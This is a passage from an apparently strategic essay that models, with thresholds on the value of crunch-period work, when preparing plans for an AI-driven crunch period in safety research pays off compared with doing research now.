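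A bad plan can also waste time, for example by sending people to the wrong official. Add a one in five chance that the plan wastes two months. The expected saving falls from one month to 0.6 months, which is a twentieth of W, and the threshold rises to 100. If the chance of success is only one in ten, the results are much worse:

| Chance of saving two months | Chance of wasting two months | Preparation pays if W is more than |
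|---|---|---|
| 50% | none | 60 |
| 50% | 20% | 100 |
| 10% | none | 300 |
| 10% | 20% | never pays |

In the last row, the plan wastes more time than it saves on average, so it would not be worth using even if it took no time to prepare. A larger W increases the expected loss. In general, the threshold is 30 divided by the difference between the two chances.

Crunch-period work probably won't proceed at a steady rate. If its output doubled every three months, the first two months would produce only about 4 per cent of the year's total, and the last two about 39 per cent. Assuming an even chance of success and no risk of harm, a plan that helped people start two months sooner would be worthwhile only if W were more than about 255, compared with about 25 for a plan that prevented a two-month stoppage at the end. Planners might therefore do more good by removing obstacles to late decisions,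 such as the lack of legal authority to share a dangerous finding, than by arranging a quick start.

### Which inputs people dispute

People disagree most about W. Someone who expects AI to do years of safety research in a few months might put it in the thousands. W would be much smaller if, as Cotra fears, companies give safety only a tiny share of their AI labour. If Bowkis and colleagues are right, some of the work might even have negative value, because it would persuade people to release a dangerous model. Preparation could also raise W instead of saving time. If W is 200, an even chance of raising it by a tenth is worth 10 units, twice the value given up to prepare.

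The loss of 5 units depends on who does the planning and how much of today's research will last. If planners are twice as productive as the average researcher, every threshold in the table doubles. If AI would soon redo half of today's research anyway, giving up a twentieth of it loses 2.5 units, and the thresholds halve. The success of automated researchers therefore reduces the research lost by preparing, but it also makes it less valuable to write plans now that AI could draft later.

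The chance of saving two months is hard to estimate because no study has measured how much time planning saves in an emergency like this one. Research on firms and teams suggests that planning helps a little on average. The estimate must also allow for the plan going unused, as the pandemic playbook did. A pessimist could reasonably put the chance at one in ten, and an optimist at one in two.

Some people also doubt that there will be a crunch period. If the probability of one is only one half, both probabilities in the table halve and the thresholds double, while research on present models keeps most of its value. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that much preparation wastes little if it turns out to be unnecessary, and they compare preparing to buying home insurance. This argument is more convincing for publishing a rule than for work that takes a year of a senior researcher's time.

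The first threshold also depends on the length of the crunch period. If preparation still saved two months of a six-month period, the threshold would fall from 60 to 30, but people would have less time to use the plan.

Cotton-Barratt noticed that replacing one colleague's estimates with another's could reverse his conclusion, and the same can happen here. Suppose two people agree that W is 150. The first thinks a plan has a 50 per cent chance of saving two months and a 20 per cent chance of wasting them. The threshold is then 100, which is below W, so the first person should prepare. The second agrees about the chance of wasting two months but thinks the chance of saving them is only 30 per cent. That raises the threshold to 300, which is above W, so the second person should do research instead.
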